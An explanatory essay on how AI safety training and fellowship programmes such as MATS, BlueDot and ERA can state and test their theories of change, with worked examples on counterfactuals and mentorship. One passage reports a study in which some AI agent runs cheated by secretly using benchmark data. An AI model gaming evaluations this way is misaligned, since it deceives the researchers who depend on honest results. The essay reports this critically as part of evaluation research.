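# Theories of Change for AI Safety Training and Fellowship Programmes: Stating and Testing the Causal Mechanisms

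## What a theory of change is and what AI safety training programmes do

AI safety is a young field of research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026), a guide from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that the number of people working in the field full time grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand in 2025. Much of their training happens outside university degrees, in short courses, bootcamps, research fellowships and job placement schemes.

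The people who run and fund AI safety training and fellowship programmes claim that teaching people, finding them mentors and introducing them to employers leads to more or better safety work than would have happened anyway. A theory of change is a written account of that causal claim. It describes how a programme's activities should cause its intended results and includes the assumptions each step depends on.

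### Theory of change and logic model

Many organisations draw up a logic model instead, and many people use the two terms interchangeably. A logic model is a one-page chart with a column each for inputs (money, staff, mentors), activities (seminars, projects), outputs and outcomes. It doesn't include the reasons why one column should lead to the next. The UNM Evaluation Lab's *Logic Models v. Theories of Change* (2026), a set of teaching slides from the University of New Mexico, summarises a logic model as "we plan to do X, which will give Y result" and a theory of change as "if we do X then Y will change because", which has to be completed with a reason.

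Clark and Anderson (2004), in *Theories of Change and Logic Models*, give the example of an after-school programme meant to raise reading scores. In the logic model, the programme is an activity and higher scores are an outcome, with attendance perhaps between them. The theory of change adds that scores will rise only if pupils come at least three days a week for at least sixty days and the lessons focus on literacy and a love of reading. These conditions make the theory testable. Flat scores would count against it if the programme had met the conditions, but not if pupils had come only once a week.

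According to the *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK Government's evaluation handbook for civil servants, a theory of change includes the causal steps, the assumptions behind them, the strength of the evidence for each assumption and the wider circumstances. The diagram only represents this theory, so adding arrows to a logic model does not turn it into a theory of change. The handbook also suggests writing a negative programme theory, which lists all the reasons why the steps might not happen. None of this has a standard format, and Clark and Anderson complained that funders penalised applicants for a confusion that the funders shared.

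### Where the method comes from

In the early 1990s American foundations were paying for "comprehensive community initiatives", which tried to improve schooling, health care, housing and employment in a poor neighbourhood all at once. Nobody was sure how to evaluate them. The Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation, convened a roundtable on the problem and published a book about it in 1995, to which the evaluation researcher Carol Weiss contributed. The Wallace Foundation's *Theory of change tool for strategic planning* (2023) reports her diagnosis that the people behind the initiatives had not worked out how change would unfold, and so gave little attention to the early and middle steps needed to reach the distant goal.

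Weiss, in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), proposed that evaluators should draw out these unspoken theories, write them out in detail and collect data on each step. Her worked example, a job-training programme for disadvantaged young people, also fits AI safety fellowships well. She split the programme into fifteen "micro-steps". Young people must hear of the training, sign up, attend regularly and learn what the trainers teach; then they must look for work, jobs must exist nearby, employers must hire them, and they must stay. Even if each step held for 95 per cent of people, independently of the others, all fifteen would hold for fewer than half. Weiss thought failures at these steps explained why job training usually achieved so little. In the best cases, she reported, it raised employment among participants by 5 to 10 per cent. In a San Diego scheme that policymakers celebrated,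 about 6 per cent more of the participants than of the control group were in work after two years, and the difference had shrunk by the fifth.

She also asked what else might explain the problem a programme sets out to solve. Training may help if young people are out of work because they lack skills, but if the local economy has few entry-level jobs, better-trained people will compete for the same few jobs.

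Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley made that dependence on circumstances central to realist evaluation, the method they set out in a 1997 book. *Realist evaluation*, a guide from TASO, an English centre for evidence on higher education, quotes their principle that "causal outcomes follow from mechanisms acting in contexts", usually shortened to context + mechanism = outcome. The UK Government's *Supplementary Guide* (2025) on the method gives the example of gunpowder, which explodes when sparked only if it is dry and in a confined space.

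When a programme works with people, the mechanism lies in how they respond to what it offers. Pawson and Tilley (2004) give the example of a school breakfast club in *Realist Evaluation*. The club might improve learning because hungry children get a meal, because it gets children into school before they can wander off, or because teachers hear about trouble early. It might also give children a place to plan misbehaviour. An evaluator who finds that breakfast clubs improve learning still doesn't know which of these mechanisms to reproduce at the next school. Pawson and Tilley also note that the success of job training depends on "whether there is work to be had". An AI safety course could likewise redirect the career of a physicist who has never met a safety researcher but do nothing for one who already works alongside several.

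The UK Government recommends using experiments and similar methods to estimate the size of an effect, and theory-based methods to explain it. Pawson and Tilley opposed the standard experiment, which compares people who get the programme with people who do not, because they thought it stripped out context. Their position goes too far for the present purpose, because a funder who knows exactly how a fellowship helps people, but not how many it helps, cannot decide whether to pay for another one.

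In *Theory-Based Evaluation*, a retrospective written ten years after another of Weiss's essays on the subject, Rogers (2007) found that programme theory was common in evaluation but often used simplistically.

### The terms in one example

Suppose an eight-week evening course teaches thirty people to test language models for dangerous abilities. All thirty finish, and each completes a small project. A year later, nine of them have jobs in AI safety.

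The thirty trained people and their thirty projects are outputs, the things a programme directly delivers. The nine jobs are an outcome, a change in participants or in the field that follows from the outputs. The distinction is useful because organisers control their outputs and can count them on the last day, so it is tempting to measure nothing else, though Pawson and Tilley decline to draw a hard line between outputs and outcomes. J-PAL's *Measuring Impact* (2025), a presentation from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials of social programmes, describes a tutoring platform with data on how many pupils used it and how many questions they submitted, but none on whether they learned anything.

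A mechanism is the process by which an activity produces an outcome. In the evening course, hiring managers might use finished projects to judge applicants, or an instructor's reference might persuade an employer to offer an interview. Each mechanism depends on assumptions, which are conditions that must hold for it to work. For example, hiring managers must open the projects, and employers must be hiring.

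The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people and the same jobs without the course. If six of the thirty would have found safety jobs anyway, the course added only three people to the field, although its organisers can truthfully report that nine found such jobs. It added even fewer if equally good applicants would otherwise have filled those three jobs. According to J-PAL, the counterfactual can only be inferred from a comparison group. Few AI safety programmes publish such a comparison.

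Choosing the comparison group badly brings in a selection effect, a difference between participants and others that existed before the programme and that an evaluator can mistake for its result. Imagine that the organisers compare their thirty graduates with thirty classmates of theirs who never applied, two of whom now work in AI safety. The gap is seven jobs, and it splits into two parts:

9 − 2 = (9 − 6) + (6 − 2)

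Three of the seven are due to the course. The other four are due to the selection effect, because people who give up their evenings to study AI safety were already more likely to end up working in it. Competitive admissions usually widen this part of the gap, since the organisers try to pick the people most likely to succeed.

### Four kinds of programme

Introductory courses are the shortest commitment and the easiest to enter. At BlueDot Impact, the best-known provider, participants read set texts and discuss them online in small groups, usually part-time over several weeks. They learn the case for worrying about advanced AI and get an overview of what people are doing about it. By the end, they should know whether they want to go further and, if so, where to apply. According to 80,000 Hours, BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021 and has a staff of seven.

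Bootcamps teach a technical skill full time, usually in person. ML4Good's camps last a week or two, and ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) runs for about a month in London. Participants spend most of the day writing code to build machine-learning models and examine how they work. Applicants need some programming and mathematics before they start, so fewer people qualify than for an introductory course. The intended next step is a research fellowship or a job as a research engineer.

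In a mentored research fellowship, participants do research under a professional researcher. MATS, in Berkeley and London, is the leading example. LASR Labs in London puts fellows into small teams that each write a paper, ERA is based in Cambridge, and SPAR is remote and part-time. MATS (2026) advertised its autumn fellowship as ten weeks with a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Redwood Research, with a stipend of $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. The stipend and computing alone come to about $30,000 per fellow. MATS also provides research managers, who help fellows scope and finish their projects, and ends with a symposium where fellows present their results. Some fellows stay on for six months or more. The aim is for fellows to move into research posts, though a few alumni start their own organisations.

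Placement schemes include a job as part of the programme. Horizon places people with technical knowledge in American government offices and think tanks, and Talos prepares people for AI policy work in Europe. 80,000 Hours describes the Tarbell Fellowship as training writers in AI journalism and paying them a stipend while they work in professional newsrooms. Placements run from a few months to a year or more. Research fellows must still persuade an employer to hire them after the programme ends. Tarbell fellows work in a newsroom from early on, so the weak point in the theory of change is instead whether that newsroom or another one will pay for their work once the stipend stops.

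The boundaries between types of programme are loose. MATS's autumn 2026 cohort has a new track for people who want to found organisations or build the field, which is quite different from a research apprenticeship. People also move through several programmes in turn, and a common route for researchers goes from BlueDot to ARENA, then SPAR, then MATS. When someone who took this route is hired, all four organisations can truthfully list the same job among their results.

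### Scale in 2026

Research fellowships alone expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026), a review of what people in the field have published about hiring. Żurek also identified roughly 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships and guessed that they produce graduates in the mid-hundreds each year. Programmes for everyone else are small. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of about 300 non-research fellows in 2026 from Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run such programmes.

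Those figures are surprisingly high for a field of a little over a thousand people in 2025. Three explanations are probably all true to some degree: AI safety is hiring very fast, many fellows will not find work in it, and the totals count some people twice because they did two fellowships. The published estimates do not separate these effects.

Applicants far outnumber places. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers for the summer 2026 cohort, a rate of 5.7 per cent. That cohort had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, up from 98 fellows and 57 mentors in MATS's *Summer 2025* programme, and MATS is moving to three cohorts a year. Many other research fellowships are harder to enter, with acceptance rates below 3 per cent, according to Żurek. Such rates somewhat exaggerate the scarcity of places, because one person may apply to six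 programmes and be counted as a rejection by five. Even with many applicants, several fellowships admitted fewer people than they had room for.

The best single figure for funding comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety work. Its capacity-building team, which aims to increase the number of talented people working to prevent global catastrophes, gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* by Bergal (2026), who works on the team. The sum covers much more than training. Recipients include MATS and BlueDot, but also 80,000 Hours, university groups, conferences and the shared offices at Constellation, and the team's remit includes catastrophic risks other than AI. The figure also excludes spending by other funders, so it gives a sense of how much money is at stake but can't be used to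 calculate the cost per fellow.

The effect of these programmes is harder to establish. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of BlueDot's 7,000 participants now work full time in AI safety. It reasons that if the courses made each of them only about 10 per cent more likely to join the field, BlueDot would deserve credit for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. But the 10 per cent is an assumption, and the estimate varies with it, from about ten careers at 1 per cent to about 500 at 50 per cent. A designer or funder who wants a firmer answer has to work out what the programme changes and how anyone could tell.

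## Stating what the programme is meant to change, for whom and by when

Marius Hobbhahn took part in MATS in early 2023. He had been preparing for a career in AI safety since his first week at university in 2015 and already had a grant for safety research, so MATS did not bring him into the field. But in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal quotes him as saying that Apollo Research, which he went on to start, "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

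"More talent in AI safety" covers both of these changes and several others. A programme can succeed at one and fail at the rest, so its designers need to say which one they are aiming for.

### Six claims behind "more talent"

| Claim | What has to be true | What evidence would count |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion: the programme brings in people who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety | Participants were heading elsewhere, and they stay in the field | Career plans recorded at application, and a lasting gap between participants and similar people who did not take part |
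| Acceleration: people who would have entered anyway do so sooner or at a higher level | The route without the programme is slower or leads to a more junior post | Start dates and seniority, compared with those of similar applicants |
| Better work by people already entering | Graduates do better research than they would have done in the same job | Ratings of their work, and of comparable entrants' work, by judges who don't know who attended |
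| Matching people to more useful roles | People choose badly without help, and a better role is open to them | Changes in the roles they apply for, followed by supervisors' ratings |
| Screening candidates for employers | The programme learns things about candidates that employers could not find out as cheaply | Staff time spent per hire, and how well these hires perform beside others |
| Founding organisations | The founders would not have found the idea, the colleagues or the money elsewhere, and the organisation does useful work | Dated records of how it formed, and what would-be founders did when the programme turned them down |

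Organisers who stop following up after twelve months cannot tell whether a programme converted people who would not otherwise have entered AI safety or accelerated the careers of people who would have entered later. Suppose that a year after a programme, 40 of its 100 participants work in AI safety, against 25 of 100 similar people who did not take part. If the comparison group also reaches 40 by the third year, the programme accelerated 15 careers by up to two years each. If that group is still at 25, the programme converted 15 people.

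Successful matching can look like failure. Rachel Weinberg, whom Bergal also interviewed, took a semester off to study AI safety, decided that research was not for her, and later founded The Curve, a conference that brings together people who disagree about AI. If a research fellowship had helped her reach that decision, it would probably have recorded her as a graduate it failed to place.

When a programme is meant to screen candidates, selection is part of the service it provides. If a fellowship picks out the ten best researchers from a thousand applicants and teaches them nothing, it still saves employers the work of finding them. Screening is hard to combine with the other claims because it calls for a different programme. When MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, some wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or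 five times as many candidates but produce less research. Others found that even a three-month project was too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who works well under close supervision. A designer who wants fellows to learn as much as possible would choose the programme's length on other grounds.

### Acceleration at MATS and conversion at BlueDot

Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, has argued that much of its value comes from acceleration. In his account, becoming a safety researcher takes a long time, and many people drop out. Much of the craft is learned directly from a mentor, and few people can mentor. Without MATS, he thinks, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a city where safety researchers work and hope that one of them answered their emails. He adds that MATS deliberately picks the strongest applicants, who would presumably take a job at a safety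 organisation instead if they could get one straight away.

This is good reason to think the slower route exists, but it doesn't show how much slower that route is. A fellowship that saves people two months is worth much less than one that saves them two years. Kidd also says that many rejected applicants are proficient researchers or engineers who cannot find a better option. Finding out what those people do next would help to estimate how much time a fellowship saves.

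Introductory courses usually aim to bring people into a field. When it launched, BlueDot Impact argued that people who studied a field together over a sustained period, and explored the careers open to them, would be more likely to "make this leap" into it. Its aims have since widened. According to the web page for *AGI Strategy*, the course that most participants take first, BlueDot Impact also helps people find jobs, runs events and backs people who are starting organisations.

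A programme that aims to speed up people already committed to AI safety needs different participants from one that aims to convert newcomers. MATS strongly recommends that applicants take an introductory course first, which suits the first aim but would make it hard for MATS to claim that it converted many of them. A course organiser who wants conversions should worry if applications come mainly from people who already read about AI safety every day, even though those people will probably finish the course and find jobs at a higher rate.

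BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25 per cent of graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of completing a course. This claim includes a population, a result and a deadline, which is more than many programmes offer. But without a comparison, the figure is consistent with the course leading people into roles they would not otherwise have taken, getting them there sooner, or having no effect.

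### The multiplier argument

Bergal gives what she calls the naive case for an able researcher spending time on other people's careers. If you spend a little time getting an equally talented friend to work on safety for the rest of their life, instead of spending that time on safety work yourself, you nearly double your lifetime contribution, because you add a whole career and give up only a small part of your own.

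The gain, measured in years of the recruiter's own work, is:

gain = p × q × Y − C

Here C is the working time the recruiter gives up, p is the chance of persuading the friend, and Y is the number of extra years the friend then spends on AI safety. The variable q is the value of one of those years relative to one of the recruiter's, after subtracting any good the friend would have done in another job.

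Suppose someone spends six months recruiting a friend. The two are equally able, each has 40 working years left, and the friend's other job would have done no good. If the friend is certain to be persuaded and would never have joined otherwise, the gain is 40 − 0.5 = 39.5 years. Together they contribute 79.5 years, almost double the 40 the recruiter would have contributed alone. With a 10 per cent chance of success, the expected gain falls to 3.5 years, still well worth six months of work. But if the friend would have joined anyway six months later, the gain is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The near-doubling therefore depends on persuading people who would never have joined otherwise, so a programme that mainly helps people join sooner cannot assume it.

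Bergal accepts that the argument for recruiting depends on how good the recruiter's own work would have been, and says she has no rigorous way to compare the two. She thinks many of the newest hires at large safety organisations could found, or join early, an organisation that recruits and trains others, and would achieve more by doing so. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told her that he did not know how many of them had that ability, but that those who did should strongly consider it. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt thought that people doing research should spend more of their time helping to bring in others, which would let them do both. The argument also has a limit, because if every recruit becomes a recruiter, nobody does the safety work that makes recruiting valuable.

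Bergal's main evidence is a survey her team ran in 2023 of 329 people who were working, or seemed likely to work, on preventing global catastrophes. When asked to list the four most important influences on their careers, 60 per cent named a programme or organisation that her team was funding. University groups came first at 25 per cent, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20 per cent. Only 2 per cent named MATS, and 2 per cent named the online course that BlueDot later ran. However, both were new at the time, and the answers mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022.

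Bergal warns that her team found some respondents through the organisations it was assessing, and that a funder's name on a survey may prompt respondents to think of its grantees. A more serious problem for the multiplier argument is that the survey started with people who had entered the field, or were likely to, and asked what had influenced them. Estimating p requires starting with everyone who attended a university group and counting how many changed direction. If 82 people named a university group, p would be high with 200 attendees in total and very low with 20,000.

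The stories Bergal collected differ widely on what recruits would have done otherwise. Neel Nanda, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, had expected to go into finance and came close to accepting a trading firm's offer. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, thought the people around her at Oxford had perhaps sped her up by six months. Her colleague Julian Hazell believed he would probably have reached the field eventually, but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. Bergal chose these people because she thought their work was valuable, so their stories can't be used to estimate how common each outcome is.

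Some recruits also leave useful work behind. In the discussion below the essay, one reader asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should move to AI safety, and said they had met dozens of people who felt pressed to make a similar change. Another reader knew two doctors with strong public health backgrounds who were doing exceptional work on AI risk. Both observations can be true, and both affect q. A course that recruits from charities and hospitals has to subtract more for the work its recruits give up than a course that recruits from trading firms.

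### The deadline

The sums above are based on 40 useful years. If only the next three years count, because AI systems will then take over the work or the important decisions will already have been made, the friend can add at most three years of useful work. Six months of recruiting then needs a success rate of about 17 per cent to break even, compared with 1.25 per cent over 40 years. The deadline can therefore change whether a programme is worth running.

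One reader of Bergal's essay guessed that perhaps half of the people who start seriously on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research, and would already give less priority to the early stages of recruitment. Another reader replied that people in AI safety do very little of their good through research and most of it by helping others understand the situation. The first reader conceded that this concern about catching up applies much less to policy and communications, but pointed out that newcomers who cannot help with research will struggle to attract mentors.

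Bergal, posting as abergal, answered that people, including some university students, often go from first getting involved to doing useful work in less than a year. She made an exception for programmes aimed at much younger people, such as school pupils. Her observation comes from long experience of funding this work, but it answers only half of the objection. It does not address how long people have between becoming useful and being overtaken, which is what matters.

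Forecasts give a rough idea of that interval. In a 2026 update, AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described a milestone at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Two of the group's members moved their median forecasts about a year and a half earlier, one of them from late 2029 to mid-2028. On the mid-2028 forecast, someone who starts a course in January 2027 and becomes a useful engineer a year later has about six months before the milestone. A fellowship that gets them to that level six months sooner doubles the time available. Over a 40-year career the same six months would hardly matter, so short deadlines make acceleration more valuable relative to conversion.

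Programmes need not plan for a single date. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that work aimed at an early deadline also builds a research community, which can turn to other problems if there is more time. Organisers must still decide when to judge the result, and a programme whose graduates need three more years of training should not claim to be preparing for 2028.

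### Which skills are still worth training

AI systems already do some of the research that fellowships teach. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a strong model on a weaker model's feedback, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23 per cent of the possible improvement. Nine copies of Claude then worked on it for five days and recovered 97 per cent, at about $22 per hour of AI work. Their best method produced no significant gain when Anthropic tried it on a production model.

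*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared AI agents with human researchers at fixing ten known faults of language models, including deception and sycophancy, using benchmarks to measure each fault. The 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, each had up to eight hours to develop a method for one fault. The agents' best methods beat the human ones, and an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could test and revise their ideas and the researchers could not. However, starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. In an early trial, an agent trained an unfinished version of a production model to nearly the released model's scores on the same ten faults.

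People have kept a clearer lead in judging which research to do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with them 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. The test used only 92 pairs of proposals, so each model's score could be off by about ten points. Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap. Anthropic also suggests that agents may not need good judgement if they can cheaply try enough ideas.

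A fellowship that spends ten weeks teaching people to raise a model's score on a fixed benchmark is therefore training them for work that an agent does for $4 an hour. It would do better to teach them to choose the problem and build the benchmark, which Chen and colleagues propose to leave to people. Somebody also has to check the results, because in the same study 2.4 per cent of 1,601 agent runs involved cheating, such as secretly using benchmark data.

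Coding is a harder case. MATS Research's interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, while judgement and the ability to direct AI systems became more valuable. They also reported that junior engineers often accept bad AI-written code that senior engineers notice. Beginners may therefore still need to write a good deal of code themselves to learn to check it, and bootcamps can reasonably continue to teach coding as long as they also test whether participants can check code. In governance, the interviewees wanted people who had worked inside government and could explain technical matters to non-experts. Much of that knowledge comes from relationships and experience, so a placement is likely to keep its value longer than a research exercise.

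### The goal in one sentence

A usable goal names the people, the change, the number, the date and the comparison. With invented numbers, the organisers of an introductory course might write:

> By December 2029, at least 20 more people will be working full time in AI safety among the 400 newcomers who take our course in 2027 than among 400 similar applicants we didn't have places for.

This is a conversion goal. It restricts the course to newcomers and allows two years or more because most graduates will need further training and some of the comparison group will reach the same outcome late. Organisers who expect the important decisions to come before 2029 would need an earlier date and probably a smaller target number.

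A fellowship that aims at acceleration could write:

> The 50 committed junior researchers who finish our fellowship in August 2027 will do, on average, four more months of full-time safety research between then and December 2028 than applicants who narrowly missed a place.

If organisers count the months each participant has worked by a fixed date, they can include people who never find a post by recording zero months for them. Programmes that also aim to screen candidates or help people start organisations need a separate sentence for each of these aims.

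It is best to write these sentences before the programme starts, while the organisers do not yet know which result will flatter them.

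## Writing each causal link so that it can be tested

A designer who sets a goal such as "four more months of safety research by December 2028" also has to state the steps by which a summer of seminars and supervision would produce those months. If they write each step precisely enough, they can use a disappointing result to find where the programme went wrong.

### Working backwards from the goal

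*The Community Builder's Approach to Theory of Change*, Anderson's guide for people who lead planning sessions, recommends working backwards from the goal. Planners imagine they have reached the goal and ask what had to be in place just before it. They then ask the same about each answer until they arrive at something the programme could bring about directly.

Suppose a fellowship's graduate has a paid job doing safety research. The employer that hired her must have had some reason to think she could do the work, perhaps a finished paper or a reference from a researcher it trusted. To finish a good paper in a few months, she had to learn quickly, probably from someone who does this research for a living. Before any of that, the fellowship had to select her from many applicants.

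Working backwards from the intended outcome helps designers avoid including unnecessary activities. If they start with the job offer, they may find that no step leading to it requires a weekly speaker series, even though they can always think of something good the series might lead to.

Anderson allows only results, not actions, on the first draft of the path. She requires each result to be necessary for the goal, and all of them together to be sufficient. Careers rarely fit that rule exactly, because a paper may persuade one employer and a reference may persuade another. John Mayne, a Canadian evaluation specialist, proposes a looser standard in the Canadian Journal of Program Evaluation (2017), under which a condition belongs in the theory if it almost always has to hold for the step to work. "A paper or a reference" can then count as one condition if the designer names both.

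The method can produce too many preconditions to manage. Anderson suggests identifying four to six preconditions for each result, and repeating this for at least three rounds. With five per result, three rounds produce 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 preconditions. A chain of five or six links is enough for most fellowships, as long as the designer writes out each link in full.

### What to write for each link

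For every result on the path, Anderson has planners choose an indicator, then name the people who should change, where they stand now, how far they must move and how long that will take. These answers fix the size and date of the change. They leave out why it should happen and what would count against it. With those added, each link has seven entries:

1. Who changes.
2. What changes about them, and where they start from.
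3. The mechanism that produces the change.
4. The conditions under which the mechanism works.
5. How much change the programme expects.
6. The date by which it expects it.
7. The observation that would show the link to be false.

Writing the last entry takes more thought than reversing the fifth. If a condition didn't hold, a missed target is weak evidence about the mechanism, as with the pupils who came to Clark and Anderson's reading programme only once a week. If the conditions held and nothing changed, the link is false. Another mechanism can also produce the expected change, as with the school breakfast clubs. If employers hire fellows only because they respect the fellowship's admissions process, the organisers may hit their target and then waste next year's money on more teaching.

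Some conditions need more attention than others. Mayne singles out those that nobody is trying to bring about, which he calls at-risk assumptions. For example, a fellowship that relies on employers wanting junior staff has no control over hiring budgets. Before opening applications, its organisers could ask a dozen hiring managers how many juniors they expect to take on next year.

### ERA's theory of change

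In the summer of 2023, ERA ran an eight-week paid fellowship in Cambridge for people starting out in research on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, including AI. It published a post setting out a theory of change with four objectives: fellows would understand existential risk better, gain research skills, find out whether the career suited them, and form connections that led to later collaboration. ERA said it left out the link from more and better research to lower risk because the question was too large for the post.

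It then rated its confidence in eight assumptions:

| Assumption | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| There is demand for the fellowship | High | Conversations with funders and other organisers; more than 600 applicants |
| ERA has the resources to run it | High | Past fundraising and earlier fellowships; ties with the University of Cambridge |
| Fellows are receptive to learning | High | At least 81 per cent named learning as a top priority beforehand |
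| Projects suit the fellows | Medium | ERA matched mentors to fellows, but mentors had more influence over the research |
| Hands-on experience helps people assess a career | Medium | Earlier fellows valued testing their fit; studies from nearby fields |
| Networking leads to collaboration | High | Earlier fellows valued networking most; studies of researchers' networks |
| Researchers and policymakers will engage with fellows | Medium | The same survey answer; the range of speakers ERA attracted |
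| Fellows stay in existential risk research | Low | About 80 per cent of alumni still did relevant work, by ERA's rough count |

Few programmes have published anything this candid. ERA cited a study that counted against one of its own assumptions. In that study, internships helped people find career jobs but did not make them more confident that the job suited them.

The ratings are hard to use, though. ERA had looked at what alumni went on to do only for the last row, which it rated lowest. It explained that "low" meant a lack of evidence, not serious doubt, since its figures came from personal contact and web searches and most alumni were still studying. By that standard, it should have rated the networking assumption low as well. Fellows' enthusiasm for networking shows that they enjoyed it or expected it to be useful, but not that anyone later wrote a paper with someone they met.

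Words such as "high" also obscure the arithmetic that Weiss applied to her micro-steps. If high means 90 per cent, medium 70 per cent and low 50 per cent, the chance that eight independent assumptions all hold is 0.9⁴ × 0.7³ × 0.5, or about 11 per cent. ERA probably wasn't that pessimistic, but writing down numbers would have forced it to say which assumptions could be false without the programme failing.

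ERA listed five ways the fellowship could fail: fellows might turn away from the field, learn too little, make too few connections, be dissatisfied, or produce little research. It gave no figures for any of these, although it said it was tracking its impact against more rigorous internal targets. The first covers only fellows whom the programme itself put off, so it would not include someone who enjoyed the fellowship but then went into banking for the salary.

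ERA noticed a deeper version of this problem. If a fellow who stays in the field is a success, and one who leaves for other valuable work is also a success, how could ERA distinguish real success from "simply rationalising all positive outcomes"? It left the question open, but one reasonable answer is to use mentors' judgements. If the fellowship helps people find out whether research suits them, the fellows who stay should, on average, be the ones their mentors privately judged best suited to it. ERA could collect and seal these judgements in the last week, then check a year later who had stayed. If the leavers had scored as highly as the stayers, that would be evidence against the claim that the fellowship helps people test their fit.

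#### The consultant's comment

An impact consultant who replied to the post ranked its theory of change in the top 10 per cent of the more than twenty they had helped develop or evaluate, but thought it lacked mechanisms. A fellowship doesn't automatically lead to its intended results, so they asked how the location, length, timing or matching of mentors made those results more likely. They also noted that nearly all the outcomes concerned fellows, although mentors might learn to supervise, staff might learn to run programmes, and the University of Cambridge might gain future students and researchers.

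The consultant added that organisations are better placed to think about mechanisms once they have a solid theory and some evidence of outcomes. That may be the usual order, but waiting makes some evidence hard to recover. If ERA thinks its events produce collaborations, it needs to record whom fellows meet there, because it can't easily reconstruct this two years later.

#### The networking assumption as a full link

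"Networking leads to collaboration" names a link without giving any of the assumptions behind it, a distinction that Mayne (2017), in *Théories du changement*, insists on. With invented figures, a full version might be:

- **Who changes:** all the fellows in one summer cohort.
- **What changes:** they start a joint paper, report or grant application with a researcher they didn't know before the summer. The starting figure is therefore zero.
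- **Mechanism:** at events, fellows discover who is working on questions close to their own, and having met in person makes it easier to propose a project later.
- **Conditions:** the researchers turn up, have time for a new project and share an interest with at least one fellow, who is still doing research that autumn.
- **How much:** 30 per cent of fellows, and at least 15 percentage points more than among applicants who narrowly missed a place.
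- **By when:** twelve months after the fellowship ends.
- **False if:** the conditions held and fellows started no more new collaborations than the near-miss applicants did. If fellows started more, but mostly with the mentors ERA had assigned to them, the events were not the reason.

Checking this would take a short survey of both groups and a look at who signed which papers. Organisers can also test the previous step, from attending events to knowing more people. The Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy* (2025) tested it in a randomised trial and found that a five-day course for British civil servants added about eight people to the average participant's professional network. The researchers took their final measurements as the course ended, too early to learn whether those contacts had any later effect.

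ERA's current web page, *Alumni outcomes*, presents testimonials and a selection of alumni from the more than 200 fellows ERA has supported, without rates or a comparison group. One 2023 fellow credits the networks they developed there and thinks it highly likely that they would not have their present position without the fellowship. This is weak evidence that networking leads to jobs, which would need a separate link in the theory of change.

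### MATS, LISA and the case for leaving some of it unwritten

SERI (2022), the Stanford group that ran MATS at the time, included a theory of change in its call for applicants to the second cohort. SERI identified mentors' time as the limiting factor, and much of the programme's design followed from that. Mentors wrote their own selection questions and could leave at any time, and the organisers would rather risk rejecting a strong applicant than admit a weak one.

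SERI also said that capable people were not already doing this research because they lacked contacts who could lead them to a mentor, peers to discuss ideas with, financial security, or the appetite for a risky career move. MATS offered help with most of these barriers, including shared housing and offices and up to $22,000 in grants. If SERI's explanation is right, applicants who already have savings, colleagues and a willing mentor should gain little from MATS, and those who have none of these should gain most. If both groups gained equally, the barriers would not be the explanation.

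SERI left out quantities and dates. It called one-to-one mentoring the best and quickest way to learn alignment theory research but, like Kidd, did not estimate the time saved. It also hoped that scholars would become mentors, which matters a great deal if mentors are the constraint. A mentor who takes five scholars a year for four years trains twenty people. At least one of them must become an equally active mentor to replace the first, and more than one must do so for the supply of mentors to grow. SERI could have made this link testable by setting a target for the share of scholars who become mentors and a date for reaching it.

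Even the central assumption needs rechecking from time to time, because an extra hour of mentoring is worth less to a programme that can't pay for another scholar. In summer 2023, for example, a shortage of money also limited the number of scholars at MATS, which had to divide the available places among its mentors.

MATS has since filled some of the gaps that the consultant found at ERA. It asks about results for mentors, and after the winter 2023–24 programme it reported that their mentoring ability had improved by 18 per cent on average. It has also given a mechanism for keeping the staff who support scholars separate from those who evaluate them. The separation is meant to get scholars to bring up problems they would hide from a mentor. It isn't working if support staff hear only about problems the mentors already know of.

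Owen Cotton-Barratt has defended leaving part of a theory unwritten. When he started the Research Scholars Programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he was fairly sure that some version of such a programme would be valuable, and he wanted to find out which version by running one. He shared parts of his thinking with colleagues, who developed their own unwritten theories as they joined. He thinks a written theory helps people agree on priorities and notice mistakes, but it may be cruder than the organisers' actual judgement, and publishing it misleads people if the organisers follow that judgement instead. He admitted that these drawbacks resonated with him emotionally and that he might be too reluctant to write things down.

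There is a case for leaving the theory of change unwritten during the first run of a new kind of programme, because an organiser who commits to a target in the first month may spend the year pursuing the wrong thing. That case weakens with each cohort, because almost any result can be made to fit an unwritten theory, and outsiders can't check whether this has happened. An easy compromise is to write the causal links down as guesses, date them and keep the old versions.

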